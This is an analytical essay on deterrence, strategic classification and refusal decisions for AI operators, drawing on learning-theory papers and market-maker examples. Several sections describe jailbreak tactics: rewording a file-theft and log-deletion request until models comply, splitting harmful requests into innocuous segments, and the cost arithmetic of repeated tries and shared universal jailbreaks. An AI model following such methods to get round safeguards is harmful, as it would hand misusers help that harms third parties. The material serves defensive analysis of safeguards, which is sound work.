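An AI operator can write random checks into its software, which may make a promise to keep checking easier to keep than a human inspector's. Claimants must still believe that nobody will turn the checks off once fraud falls, and audit practice is a better guide to that than theory.

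The share of claims an operator must commit to inspecting depends on the penalty and on how reliably inspections catch false claims. If getting caught costs a fraudster only 10, perhaps the price of opening a new account, the operator must inspect 91% of claims to deter him. With the original penalty of 400, the operator must inspect 40% of claims if inspections catch half of the false ones. If they catch fewer than one in five, even inspecting every claim would not deter fraud.

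A rate of exactly 20% also leaves the claimant indifferent, so the deterrent can fail if the inspector slightly misjudges what the claimant stands to gain. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) shows that this fragility is typical. If the follower's payoffs are fixed and the leader's come from any continuous distribution, then with probability one the best commitment is either a single action or an unstable mixture. A sensible inspector would therefore promise more than the minimum. At 25%, a false claim loses the claimant 25 on average, and the extra inspections cost only 0.5 per claim.

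### A published threshold

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) treats a published decision rule as a commitment of this kind. A firm announces the rule, and applicants then change their details if acceptance is worth the effort or expense. The firm wants its decisions to match what applicants were like before they changed anything. In one of the paper's examples, the number of books in a child's home predicts success at school. If a school used that number to decide admissions, parents could fill an attic with unread books.

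Suppose a lender scores applicants from 0 to 99, in whole points, and those with 50 or more are qualified. Applicants can game their scores upward with one unit of effort per point, and they will put in up to 10 units to be accepted. If the lender publishes a threshold of 50, unqualified applicants with scores of 40 to 49 will game their scores to reach it. A threshold of 60 separates qualified from unqualified applicants, because someone with 49 would need 11 units of effort to reach it. But applicants with scores of 50 to 59 must now put in between 1 and 10 units to be accepted, even though they were already qualified.

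Now suppose some applicants are professionals who can game the score at 0.2 a point. At that rate, they can raise their scores by up to 50 points, so with a threshold of 60, any of them who starts with 10 or more gets in.

| Published threshold | Lowest original score that passes: ordinary applicants | Lowest original score that passes: professionals |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 0 |
| 60 | 50 | 10 |
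| 100 | 90 | 50 |

No threshold is right for both groups. If 50 of 1,000 applicants are professionals and both groups' scores are spread evenly, a threshold of 60 lets in 20 unqualified professionals. Each point above 60 keeps out, on average, half an unqualified professional and 9.5 qualified ordinary applicants. Raising the threshold is therefore worthwhile only if accepting an unqualified professional costs the lender more than 19 times as much as refusing a qualified applicant. Above that ratio, the best threshold is 100, which turns away 380 qualified people to stop 20 professionals. As with the dealer whose market closes, a small change in the estimated ratio can change the best policy completely.

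Hardt and colleagues assume that everyone faces the same gaming costs and that the firm knows them. They show that a firm can efficiently learn a rule close to the best possible if costs are "separable". Roughly, this means that the cost of a change depends on the value of the new position minus the value of the old one, like the price of the extra books. For general costs, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no fast method exists unless P = NP. On spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when the assumed costs were only roughly right.

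*Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017) drops the assumption that the firm knows the costs, which can now differ from person to person. It also assumes that only bad actors game the rule, as spammers do. The firm posts a rule, sees a person's details, which may have been altered, and then learns whether that person was good or bad. If the rule is linear and costs rise faster than the size of the change, the firm's average loss approaches that of the best fixed rule, allowing for how people would have responded to it. Even that rule may be poor, as the professionals show.

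Both models also assume that the rule does not affect who applies, which leaves out an important part of adverse selection. In practice, a threshold that is easy to game will attract more professionals. If professionals made up 200 of the 1,000 applicants, the lender should raise the threshold once a wrong acceptance cost more than 4 times as much as a wrong refusal, rather than 19 times.

A strict threshold can also have a benefit. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models applicants who can either manipulate their score or become better qualified, which is harder but tends to raise the score further. A firm that anticipates both responses sets a stricter threshold, which leads more people to improve. The burden on applicants near the threshold could therefore be less wasteful when the score measures something they can work on, such as financial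 stability, but this is little help against someone filing a false claim.

### What secrecy costs

Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution" to people aiming at the threshold, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from past decisions. Secrecy can also hurt the firm while the threshold stays hidden.

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the "price of opacity" as the firm's error rate when applicants respond to their guess at the rule, minus its error rate when they respond to the rule itself. Suppose the lender with only ordinary applicants keeps its threshold of 60 secret, and everyone believes it is 58. Applicants with scores of 50 to 57 pay to reach 58, those with 58 or 59 do nothing, and all of them are rejected, so a two-point mistake shuts out qualified applicants across a ten-point range. If everyone believed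 the threshold was 62, only those with 50 or 51 would give up, and others would pay slightly more than they needed to.

Ghalme and colleagues prove that keeping a decision rule secret reduces accuracy whenever the share of people whose outcome secrecy changes is more than twice the published rule's error rate. They also tested this on 20,222 loan records, with simulated applicants who learned the rule from examples of past decisions. Secrecy lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few examples, and still by about 4 points when they had seen 4,096. With few examples, the secret rule rejected about half of the qualified applicants who would have passed under a published rule, so secrecy would most hurt people with few contacts to learn from.

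The price of opacity can be negative, because some of the applicants who guess the rule wrongly are unqualified. The model also assumes that the firm chooses its rule as though applicants knew it. A firm that could predict applicants' mistakes would do better, but secrecy makes those mistakes harder to predict.

Telling people part of the truth sometimes works better than telling them everything or nothing. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2 and people with 1.9 or more are qualified. Acceptance is worth 1, and raising a score by 1 costs 1. If the firm publishes its threshold, the best choice is 2, the highest possible score. But anyone who starts above 1 can reach 2 for less than acceptance is worth, so the firm judges only 55% of people correctly.

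Suppose instead that applicants think the threshold is 1.8 with 90% probability and 2 with 10% probability, and the firm confirms only that it is one of the two. Going from 1.8 to 2 takes 0.2 but raises the perceived chance of acceptance by just 10 percentage points, which is worth 0.1. Only people who already have about 1.9 gain by going to 2, so the firm judges everyone correctly. This works because applicants think the wrong threshold is much more likely, and they would correct that belief as soon as people with 1.8 started being rejected.

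Cohen and colleagues also prove a more general result for rules that use a single score and set the threshold at or above the true standard. Complete secrecy never leads to more wrong acceptances than full disclosure, while full disclosure leads to the fewest wrong refusals. An operator that worries mainly about harmful acceptances therefore has some reason to keep its rule secret. But the result assumes that people's beliefs about the rule are fixed, and an attacker who can submit many requests will revise those beliefs.

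### Rules that stay random in public

An operator can instead publish several rules and choose among them at random for each decision. Suppose acceptance is worth 10 to a forger and forging either of two documents costs 6. If the operator always checks the first document, forging it brings a net gain of 4. If the operator checks one at random, with equal odds, forging one document brings an expected benefit of 5 for a cost of 6, and forging both brings 10 for a cost of 12. Neither is worthwhile, even though the forger knows exactly how the system works. Checking both documents would also deter forgery, but it would double the operator's work.

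Random choice helps only when forgery is neither too cheap nor too expensive. If forging a document costs 1, a forger pays 2 to forge both and passes every time. If it costs more than 10, nobody forges anything, even under a fixed rule.

Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, found the same pattern in data on houses, consumer credit and card fraud, with simulated applicants. An equal mixture of two decision trees was more accurate than the best single tree when gaming costs were intermediate. At the most favourable cost in each dataset, the gains were 15, 8 and 13 percentage points respectively. Using more than two trees added little. Geary and Gouk also prove that the best mixture never does worse than the best single rule, since an operator can put all the weight on that rule.

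They then compared the mixture with keeping one fixed rule secret. The secret rule did as well or better at first. But in the card-fraud data it lost its advantage once applicants had pooled reports of about 100 decisions, even though 5% of the reports were wrong. The mixture kept its advantage because applicants cannot predict the next random draw from past decisions. The partial disclosure that Hikri and Rosenfeld propose also lost its advantage once applicants could tell the candidate rules apart.

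These results assume that everyone has the same known gaming costs and maximises their average payoff. The operator must also actually choose at random, which outsiders may need to audit, and will treat some identical people differently. A more serious problem for an AI system is that the model gives each applicant only one decision, while users can try again. A request that passes half the time has a 99.9% chance of passing at least once in ten tries. The operator could instead make one lasting draw per user, but then each user can learn which rule applies to him. Random rules therefore need a limit on retries or a real penalty for failing.

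### When a better-informed AI leaves the defender worse off

Secrecy is harder still for an AI system whose job is to give information. A list of ways a colleague might undermine you also helps someone who wants to undermine a colleague. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) ask whether an AI could give advice that helps only the defender when the attacker can also read it.

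If an AI gives the defender enough information to find her best strategy in every typical zero-sum game, it also gives the attacker enough to find his, because anyone who knows the best defence can work out the best attack by solving a set of linear equations. The proof assumes that the attacker can solve such equations and any problem the defender can solve. The result matters only if the attacker could not have found his strategy unaided. It does not apply if the AI can tell the two sides apart, for example by vetting its users.

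Choosing what to reveal can still help. In one of Mattsson and colleagues' examples, four situations are equally likely. Knowing the situation helps the defender in two of them and the attacker in the other two. The defender gets 1/2 on average if the AI reveals everything or nothing, and 3/4 if it reveals the situation only in the two where knowing it helps her. The attacker can then infer from the AI's silence that he is in one of the other two, but not which.

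In games that are not zero-sum, a well-meaning AI can do harm merely by being present. Suppose a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker doesn't know which. The defender's payoff is listed first below.

| Attacker's choice | If she is strong | If she is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Major attack | 0, −2 | −10, 3 |
| Minor attack | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| No attack | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |

Without the AI, the attacker does best with a minor attack, and the defender gets 2. In the second case, the defender has an AI that knows her strength, can prove it publicly, and always does what is best for her at that moment. If she is strong, the AI reveals this and the attacker stays away. But the attacker now takes silence as a sign of weakness and responds with a major attack. The defender gets 3 when strong and −10 when weak, an average of −3.5.

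Private advice can also hurt the player who receives it. In another example, an AI tells only the defender which of two guesses is correct. The attacker cannot see the message, but he knows she will now guess instead of declining to guess, so he changes his choice, and her payoff falls from 3 to 2.

In both examples, the defender would do as well as without the AI if it could commit in advance to a policy that reveals nothing. It faces the inspector's problem, because breaking the policy looks worthwhile each time. Mattsson and colleagues chose the payoffs to show that such harm is possible, and assumed that the attacker knows the AI is there and what it is trying to do, so the examples are not evidence of how common the harm is. Under these conditions, though, a fixed, public policy protects the people it serves from harm that case-by-case helpfulness would allow.

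### Who leads and who follows

An operator that publishes its policy first may still be the follower. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that which side leads depends on how fast each side updates. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers can tailor their messages to it, so the operator leads. If the operator retrains the filter every few hours and spammers change tactics once a week, the spammers lead, because they have to plan for how the filter will adapt to their new messages. Ride-hailing drivers have led in this way by logging off together, waiting for the pricing system to raise fares, and logging back on.

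Both sides can do better when people commit first and the platform follows. Suppose a platform predicts an outcome from a score, and the best weight on the score is 1 when nobody manipulates it. People want high predictions and can raise their scores by up to 2 units. If the platform commits first, people add the full 2 units whatever the weight, so the platform cuts the weight to 0.2. Manipulation then raises people's predictions by 0.40, and the platform's loss is 0.40 above the unavoidable minimum. If people commit first, they add only 1 unit because they know that more manipulation would make the platform give the score less weight. The platform then sets the weight at 0.5. People's gain rises to 0.50, and the platform's excess loss falls to 0.25.

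Zrnic and colleagues derive this for linear regression, which predicts a number, and find that both sides also prefer that the people lead in a model that predicts yes or no. The advantage disappears when people can manipulate only a little. To show that the two sides reach these outcomes, Zrnic and colleagues assume that one side updates much faster than the other, that both learn to respond well over time, and that both sides' losses are mathematically well behaved.

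The example also treats the people as a single player. One person among thousands barely affects the weight, so he would add the full 2 units and leave others to hold back. If everyone did that, the weight would return to 0.2 and neither side would gain from the change of roles. The model may roughly fit drivers who can coordinate, but it probably doesn't fit scattered fraudsters.

Following can also be much worse than leading. Suppose the inspector from the earlier example adjusts his inspections every day to the current fraud rate, while fraudsters plan months ahead. If they keep false claims just below 10%, an inspection never pays for itself, so he never inspects. He loses almost 10 per claim, compared with about 2 if he had committed to a fixed inspection rate. Fraudsters who fail to coordinate may push the fraud rate high enough that he inspects again, but in equilibrium he still loses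 10. A dealer benefits from repricing quickly because his old price is wrong, and an operator that pays claims may likewise want to retrain its fraud model often. But the operator should keep its rate of random inspections steady, even when they find nothing.

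## When refusing is better than charging more

A dealer can recover his losses by charging other customers more, but an AI system's answers may harm someone who isn't a customer. If the system helps a poisoner avoid detection, no fee can undo the harm, so the operator mainly has to decide whether the system should answer at all.

### Weighing harm against help

Suppose a request comes from a misuser with probability *p*, and from a benign user otherwise. Answering a misuser causes harm *H*, and answering a benign user brings a benefit *B*, measured in the same units. The operator should answer if

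*pH* ≤ (1 − *p*)*B*.

If *H* is 5,000, *B* is 1, and one request in 1,000 comes from a misuser, each answer causes an expected harm of 5 and an expected benefit of just under 1. The operator should refuse, even though this turns away 999 benign users for every misuser. Answering becomes worthwhile only when misusers send fewer than about one request in 5,000.

An operator that is unsure of *p* should use the average value of *p*. Suppose there is a 90% chance that misusers send one request in 10,000 and a 10% chance that they send one in 100. The average is about one in 900, so the operator should refuse, even though answering is probably worthwhile.

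To cover the expected harm, the operator would have to charge about 5 for an answer that is worth 1 to a benign user. Benign users would leave, and misusers, who may value the answer at far more than 5, would stay. The dealer's market closed in the same way. A dealer's margin at least reduces his loss to each informed customer, whereas a fee doesn't reduce the harm a misuser does to a third party.

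Screening works better because it lowers *p*. If identity checks stop nine misusers in ten, the share of misusers falls to one in 10,000, the expected harm falls to 0.5, and answering becomes worthwhile. Because the alternative is to refuse everyone, these checks are worth having until they turn away about half of benign users. But if checks stop fewer than 80% of misusers, the operator should refuse everyone, even if the checks never turn away a benign user.

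In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) propose a similar comparison for cybersecurity requests. Experts rate how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how much technical skill it would supply, how much harm the attack could do, how much the answer would help a defender, and how often legitimate users make such requests. If anyone could find the same help with a web search, answering adds little to either *H* or *B*.

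The experts ignore the purpose a user gives, because misusers can lie about it. Linder and colleagues show why this matters using a request to copy files that seem to contain passwords and then delete the activity logs. Three leading models refused the request, then complied when it was given a different introduction. The framework relies on expert judgement, and each organisation must decide how much risk to accept, so an operator still has to find its own values for *p*, *H* and *B*.

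When *H* is large enough, the operator should refuse even if almost everyone who asks is benign. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, tells Claude to refuse to help make weapons that could kill many people, even when the user is probably doing legitimate work such as vaccine research, because the risk of helping a malicious user is too high. It also counts needless refusals as failures, for example when a model mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one because of superficial features.

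### Partial answers

Easley and O'Hara's dealer can cap his loss on a trade by limiting its size. A chatbot can do something similar by giving only part of an answer. Linder and colleagues describe a series of requests that starts with scanning a private program for security flaws. The next request also asks for code that exploits any flaws, and the last asks the model to find targets and run the code against them. A model that only scans the program gives the program's owner much of what he needs but leaves an attacker with most of the work.

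Suppose a partial answer keeps 60% of the benefit in the earlier example but only 10% of the harm. Its expected benefit is 0.6 and its expected harm is 0.5, so the operator should give it. In this example, a partial answer is worthwhile if the share of the harm it keeps is less than about a fifth of the share of the benefit it keeps.

This limit fails if a misuser can collect the parts one by one. If each of ten answers carries a tenth of the harm, someone who gets all ten can do all of it. Linder and colleagues call this request segmentation and cite GTG-1002, a real attack that combined many requests that each contributed little. They conclude that an operator cannot rely on judging requests one at a time, however accurately. It also has to track what each user has already received, which is difficult if people can open several accounts.

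Anthropic also wants Claude to make clear when it is holding something back, rather than present a deliberately weaker answer as its best. Claude doesn't have to give its reasons. Benign users can then look for help elsewhere, but misusers also learn that something is missing.

### Repeated attempts

A misuser whose request fails can try again. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give the chance of at least one failure of the safeguards over *n* requests as

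1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ),

where *p*₁ is the chance that the first request succeeds, and so on. If each try has a 0.1% chance, 1,000 independent tries have a 63% chance of at least one success. The attacker needs 1,000 tries on average, so at 5 cents a try, a success costs him about $50.

Now suppose the operator bans an account after every 10 failures and a new account costs $20. The attacker goes through about 100 accounts on average, which adds about $2,000 to the expected cost. An attacker who values the answer at $500 would have gone ahead before but now has no reason to. Someone determined to spend $500 anyway can afford about 240 tries, which give a 22% chance of success. If ten people do this, there is a 91% chance that at least one succeeds.

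*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how a developer could make this comparison, mainly in terms of the time misuse takes. The developer pays a red team, people who try to get past its safeguards, to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests. It records how many answers each member gets and how long they take. Banning members would interrupt their search, so the developer instead adds the time they would have lost to each ban. It estimates this time from a second team's attempts to get around its identity checks.

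The developer then estimates how much time amateurs would need to cause harm with the AI's help, and how much time they would be willing to spend. Clymer and colleagues define amateurs as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Finally, the developer subtracts the risk that would exist without the AI. The method helps an operator organise its estimates but doesn't make them reliable, since the developer in the example is hypothetical and some of the inputs come from expert surveys.

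The $50 and $2,000 figures depend on two unlikely assumptions: that every try has the same chance of success, and that one success does not help with the next. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)? (2025)* explains that the chance of every independent try failing shrinks exponentially with more tries on a single problem, but can shrink much more slowly when averaged over problems of varying difficulty.

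For example, a success rate of 0.1% could mean that 1% of wordings work 10% of the time and the rest never work. In that case, someone who picks one wording at random and sends it 1,000 times has about a 1% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 63% if he picks a new wording each time. Once he finds a wording that works, each further success takes about 10 tries and costs 50 cents. Jones and colleagues similarly find that much of the risk often comes from the few requests most likely to succeed.

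The attacker gains even more from what Clymer and colleagues call a universal jailbreak, a simple method of rewording any question so that the model answers as if it had no safeguards. With the bans in place, 100 separate successes would cost about $205,000. If the first success reveals a universal jailbreak, all 100 together cost about $2,055. If the attacker shares it with 1,000 people, finding it costs about $2 per person. The operator should therefore compare the cost of finding a jailbreak with its value to everyone who might use it. Banning the person who found it is too late once he has shared it.

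In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer tries to shorten a jailbreak's useful life. It rewards people who report jailbreaks and retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on those it has discovered. It also buys jailbreaks on the black market when the price falls to what an amateur might pay. These measures work like a dealer's repricing, but they can't take back answers the model has already given.

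### Refusal when an attacker chooses the inputs

To use the *pH* rule, an operator needs an estimate of *p*. Learning theorists have asked what a system can guarantee without one, if it can refuse inputs and an attacker can submit as many as he likes. They usually study systems that sort inputs into two kinds, such as safe and unsafe, and they assume that the correct rule belongs to a known class of rules. The *VC dimension* of this class, *d*, measures its flexibility. It is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. For example, *d* is 1 if each rule labels numbers by whether they are above some threshold.

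*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) considers a system that learns from *n* labelled examples. An attacker who knows everything about the system then takes *n* new benign inputs and replaces any number of them with his own. The system must be able to refuse inputs, because its examples may contain no information about some of them, and an attacker who finds one error can repeat it indefinitely.

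The system must also receive the new inputs, without their labels, before it decides which to refuse. An input it gets wrong may look ordinary on its own, but a thousand near-copies of it are suspicious. If the system sets its refusal rule before it receives the inputs, it cannot detect the repetition.

Goldwasser and colleagues' method first picks a rule that fits all the labelled examples. It then looks for another rule that fits them but disagrees with the first on many of the new inputs. It refuses the inputs on which the two rules disagree, and repeats the search until it finds no more such rules. The correct rule is always among the candidates, so if the system were still wrong about many inputs it had not refused, the search would have found the disagreement. False refusals are rare because the method never refuses a labelled example, and new benign inputs come from the same source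 as those examples.

With high probability, the system gets at most about √(2*d* log₂(2*n*)/*n*) of new inputs wrong and refuses at most about that share of benign inputs. If *d* is 10, the bound is about 6% with 100,000 examples and 2% with a million. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no method can do much better for some classes. Without an attacker, ten times as many examples would cut the error rate roughly tenfold, but here they cut it only about threefold.

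A chatbot has to answer each request before it sees the next, so it cannot wait for a batch. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running the check afterwards in such cases, for example once a day on the images that a filter has let through. The operator could then stop an attacker from exploiting the same error repeatedly, though the first few attempts would still succeed.

In *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, Kalai and Kanade (2021) count each refusal as a fixed loss. Their method minimises the system's worst-case loss over all rules that fit the labelled examples. With high probability, the system's average loss is at most the loss from a refusal times the share of inputs that the attacker altered, plus about 2*d* log₂(2*n*)/*n*. The system therefore does about as well as if it knew which inputs the attacker had altered and refused only those. If a refusal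 counts a tenth as much as an error, the attacker alters 5% of inputs, *d* is 10 and *n* is 100,000, the average loss is at most about 0.85%, with 0.5% from the first term and 0.35% from the second.

Both results treat all errors as equally bad. In the opening example, where *H* is 5,000, one harmful answer in 5,000 cancels the benefit of all the others. These percentage guarantees are therefore more useful for claims and payments of limited size than for requests that could lead to deaths.

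### One input at a time

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a system that must label or refuse each input as it arrives. Benign inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and an attacker can inject any number of his own among them. The system isn't told which inputs he injected, but it receives the correct label after each one. Mislabeling any input counts as an error, as does refusing a benign one, but refusing an injected input does not.

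Suppose the system is asked whether numbers between 0 and 1 are above an unknown threshold. So far, it knows that the threshold is between 0.42 and 0.47. If it had to answer every time, the attacker could cause endless mistakes by choosing numbers in that range. Instead, the system refuses those numbers and answers all others, so it never makes a mistake.

It also makes few false refusals. A benign input falls in the gap only if it is closer to the threshold than every earlier benign input on its side. The chance of this is at most 2/*n* for the *n*th benign input, so the expected number of false refusals over a million inputs is fewer than 30. The attacker's numbers can only narrow the gap, so they don't raise this bound.

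In more flexible classes, a system that answers only when it is certain may refuse almost everything. Goel and colleagues therefore let it guess when a mistake would greatly reduce its uncertainty. The system works out how much uncertainty about benign inputs would remain under each of the two possible labels. If both would leave most of it, the system refuses. Otherwise it chooses the label that would leave more uncertainty, so that a mistake removes a fixed proportion of it. Over *T* inputs, the expected number of mistakes is at most about *d*² ln *T*, with at most 6*d* false refusals. For a million inputs and *d* = 10, these limits are about 1,400 mistakes and 60 false refusals.

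In *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026) improved both figures in November with a better measure of uncertainty. Their measure starts no higher than (1 + *T*)^*d* and never falls below 1, and each mistake cuts it by at least a quarter. The number of mistakes is therefore at most *d* ln(1 + *T*)/ln(4/3), or 480 in the same example, with at most two false refusals on average. These bounds hold however many inputs the attacker injects, even if he adapts to everything the system has done.

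Both methods require the system to know the distribution of benign inputs exactly. Edelman and Goel (2026) point out in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that the obvious way to estimate what the 2023 method needs requires a number of samples that grows as *T* to a power proportional to *d*. No operator could collect that many samples for a million inputs and *d* = 10.

### When benign inputs are unfamiliar

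Edelman and Goel also prove that a system without this knowledge must do much worse. In their construction, a million inputs arrive in 1,000 blocks of 1,000. One block, chosen at random, contains the benign inputs, and the attacker supplies the rest. The system cannot tell which block is benign, so each refusal has a one in 1,000 chance of being false. The attacker also hides an exception in each block that the system cannot recognise before seeing it. Until then, any answer has roughly a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong. Whether the system answers or refuses, its errors therefore number on the order of 1,000, the square root of *T*.

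*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first method that works for every class with a finite VC dimension when the system does not know the benign distribution. But when mistakes and false refusals are balanced, each grows as *T* to the power 3/4, where *T* is the number of inputs. That is about 32,000 in a million inputs, ignoring other factors. Both papers appeared in February 2026.

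In November, Blanchard and colleagues found the best possible trade-off between mistakes and false refusals, apart from constant factors, against an attacker who fixes his inputs in advance. Their product is about *dT*, so a system that makes a tenth as many mistakes must make ten times as many false refusals. The table gives the results for a million inputs and *d* = 10. The top row shows upper bounds, and the others show orders of magnitude.

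| What the system knows about benign inputs | Mistakes | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Their exact distribution | 480 | 2 |
| Nothing in advance; set to avoid mistakes | 100 | 100,000 |
| Nothing in advance; balanced | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| Nothing in advance; set to avoid false refusals | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The table suggests that an operator should learn what its benign users ask for before many attackers arrive, perhaps by studying requests from customers whose identity it has checked. Records of ordinary traffic are less useful for this once they include attackers' requests.

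People who probe a chatbot adapt each request to the last reply, and the guarantees against adaptive attackers are weaker if the system does not know the distribution of benign inputs. Blanchard and colleagues prove a similar trade-off for some classes, including linear rules, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. But their bound on mistakes includes a term that grows as the fifth power of both the number of features and the logarithm of the number of inputs. With ten features and a million inputs, that term is about 50 billion, far more than the number of inputs, so the bound guarantees nothing. Yu and Blanchard had asked whether a system can learn every class with a finite VC dimension against adaptive attackers, and the November result does not settle this.

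### When a refusal hides the right answer

In the main model of Goel and colleagues, the system learns the correct label even after it refuses. But a bank that blocks a card payment may never find out whether the payment was genuine. Learning theorists call this *censored feedback*.

The classic version is "apple tasting", which Helmbold and colleagues introduced in 1992 with the example of a packing plant that learns to recognise rotten apples by their appearance (*Apple Tasting Revisited*, 2021). The plant finds out whether an apple is rotten only by tasting it. In the formal version in *Apple Tasting* (2023), the system predicts one of two labels and sees the correct label only when it predicts a particular one.

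A system can keep using a wrong estimate when its own refusals prevent it from collecting the evidence that would correct it. Suppose a bank's filter estimates that 30% of payments of a certain type are fraudulent, when the true figure is 1%. If the bank blocks them all, it never sees evidence against the estimate. If it lets through 100 at random, it should find about one fraud instead of the 30 the filter predicted.

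An operator cannot run that experiment with requests that could lead to deaths. It can ask people to review the requests it refused, but Linder and colleagues warn that reviewers often cannot tell the user's intent from the request.

A system can sometimes learn despite censored feedback. *Deterministic Apple Tasting (2024)* proves that if a system can learn a class in the easiest standard setting, where it sees every label, it can also learn that class from apple-tasting feedback, even without making random choices. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting (2026)*, from November, extends this work by letting the system choose the order in which it examines the inputs.

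The guarantees for refusal still hold too. When the system knows the benign distribution, it can ignore the inputs it refuses, because doing so never increases its uncertainty. Blanchard and colleagues explain that when it does not know the distribution, learning from a record of the labels it has seen fails, because its own decisions determine which inputs enter the record. For example, a filter that refuses unusual benign requests would build up a record in which benign requests all look alike, making unusual ones seem even more suspicious.

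One solution is to record every input, including the refused ones, without its label. The system uses labels only when it makes a mistake, to eliminate rules that would have made the same mistake, and it periodically restores the full set of rules. Against an attacker who fixes the inputs in advance, this gives nearly the same guarantee as seeing every label.

Glosten and Milgrom's dealer learns nothing once trade stops. The system fares better because it still receives the inputs it refuses and gets immediate feedback when an answer is wrong. A chatbot's operator can also see refused inputs, but may never learn that an answer helped someone commit a crime. None of these guarantees covers a system whose mistakes go undetected.

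### What refusing costs ordinary users

*Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) proves that a classifier cannot gain robustness by refusing more inputs without performing worse on ordinary ones. The proof covers a classifier with a fixed boundary between two kinds of input and a region in which it refuses. Enlarging that region always lowers the adversarial error, which is the share of altered inputs that the classifier misclassifies without refusing, but always raises the ordinary error, which is the share of unaltered inputs that it misclassifies or refuses.

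The result follows from how errors are counted in the added part of the region. Unaltered inputs that the classifier would have got right now count as errors, and unaltered inputs it would have got wrong still do. Altered inputs it would have got wrong no longer count as errors.

The result depends on counting the refusal of an ordinary input as a full error. Suppose the added part contains 100 ordinary inputs, and the classifier would get 45 of them wrong. By the measure in Al Makdah and colleagues, refusing them all raises the errors from 45 to 100. If a refusal counts as only 0.3 of an error, refusing them all lowers the total from 45 to 30, and the system becomes more robust and more useful to ordinary users. An operator should therefore begin by refusing the inputs on which its system does little better than guessing, and expect refusals to hurt ordinary users more as it extends them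 to inputs the system usually gets right.

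## Trading records from exchanges and automated pools

An operator that refuses a request rarely finds out what would have happened if it had answered. Traders have much better records, because the market price a few seconds after a trade shows roughly what each side gained or lost. Some of the clearest records come from automated market makers, programs that hold a pool of two assets and exchange one for the other at prices set by a formula.

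These programs run on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that process transactions in batches called blocks. Anyone can read the code. The code for Uniswap v2, for example, is under a thousand lines long, and not even its creators can change it once it is running, so anyone can work out the price of every possible trade in advance. A Uniswap v2 pool is an especially clear case of a committed policy because it has no way to exclude traders and its price changes only when someone trades.

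Investors called liquidity providers supply a pool's assets, share its trading fees and bear its losses. Suppose a pool holds 100 ether, a cryptocurrency, and $200,000 in digital dollars. The usual formula keeps the product of the two holdings constant. The price for a very small trade is the ratio of the holdings, here $2,000 per ether. Someone who buys 20 ether leaves 80 in the pool, so the pool must then hold $250,000. The buyer therefore pays $50,000 before fees, or $2,500 per ether.

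### Loss-versus-rebalancing

Now suppose ether rises by 5% on a large exchange, to $2,100. The pool's price is still $2,000, so an arbitrageur, who profits from price differences between markets, can buy 2.41 ether from the pool for $4,939 and sell it on the exchange for $5,061. The trade raises the pool's price to $2,100 and earns the arbitrageur $122. He is an informed counterparty even though the exchange price is public.

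*Automated Market Making and Loss-Versus-Rebalancing* (Milionis, Moallemi and colleagues, 2022) compares the pool with a portfolio that makes the same ether trades at the exchange's price. The value of both moves with the price of ether, so the difference between them is the cost of trading at stale prices. In the example, the portfolio is worth $410,000 after the rise and the pool $409,878.

If ether then falls back to $2,000, the pool again holds 100 ether and $200,000, while the comparison portfolio holds 100 ether and $200,241. The $241 difference is what arbitrageurs made by trading with the pool, $122 as the price rose and $119 as it fell.

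When the price of ether changes by a small fraction *r*, the pool trades ether worth about *r*/4 of its total value, at an average price halfway between the old and the new. The arbitrageur gains half the price change on that amount, or *r*²/8 of the pool's value. The values of *r*² over a day add up, on average, to the daily variance, so each day the pool loses a fraction of its value equal to the variance divided by 8.

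If daily volatility is 5%, the daily loss is 0.05²/8, or about 3.1 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the pool's value. A 0.3% fee recovers this if benign traders exchange about 10% of the pool's value each day. If volatility doubles, the loss quadruples, and benign trades must reach about 42% of the pool's value each day to cover it.

Milionis and colleagues extend the rule to any smooth price schedule that a dealer commits to for a short time. The loss depends only on volatility and on how much the dealer must sell for a given rise in price. An operator that knows both can predict its loss from a stale commitment without estimating what share of traders are informed, because it can assume that someone will always exploit the gap between its price and the market's. This works when informed traders know only the current market price. Losses to traders who know about future prices are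 much harder to quantify.

The researchers tested the measure on a Uniswap v2 pool from August 2021 to July 2022. The pool's liquidity providers had an annualized loss of about 6%, mostly because ether fell. With the effect of ether's price removed, fees exceeded stale-price losses by about 8% of the pool's value. Changes in ether's price accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in returns, so total returns were almost no help in judging whether the pricing policy was profitable.

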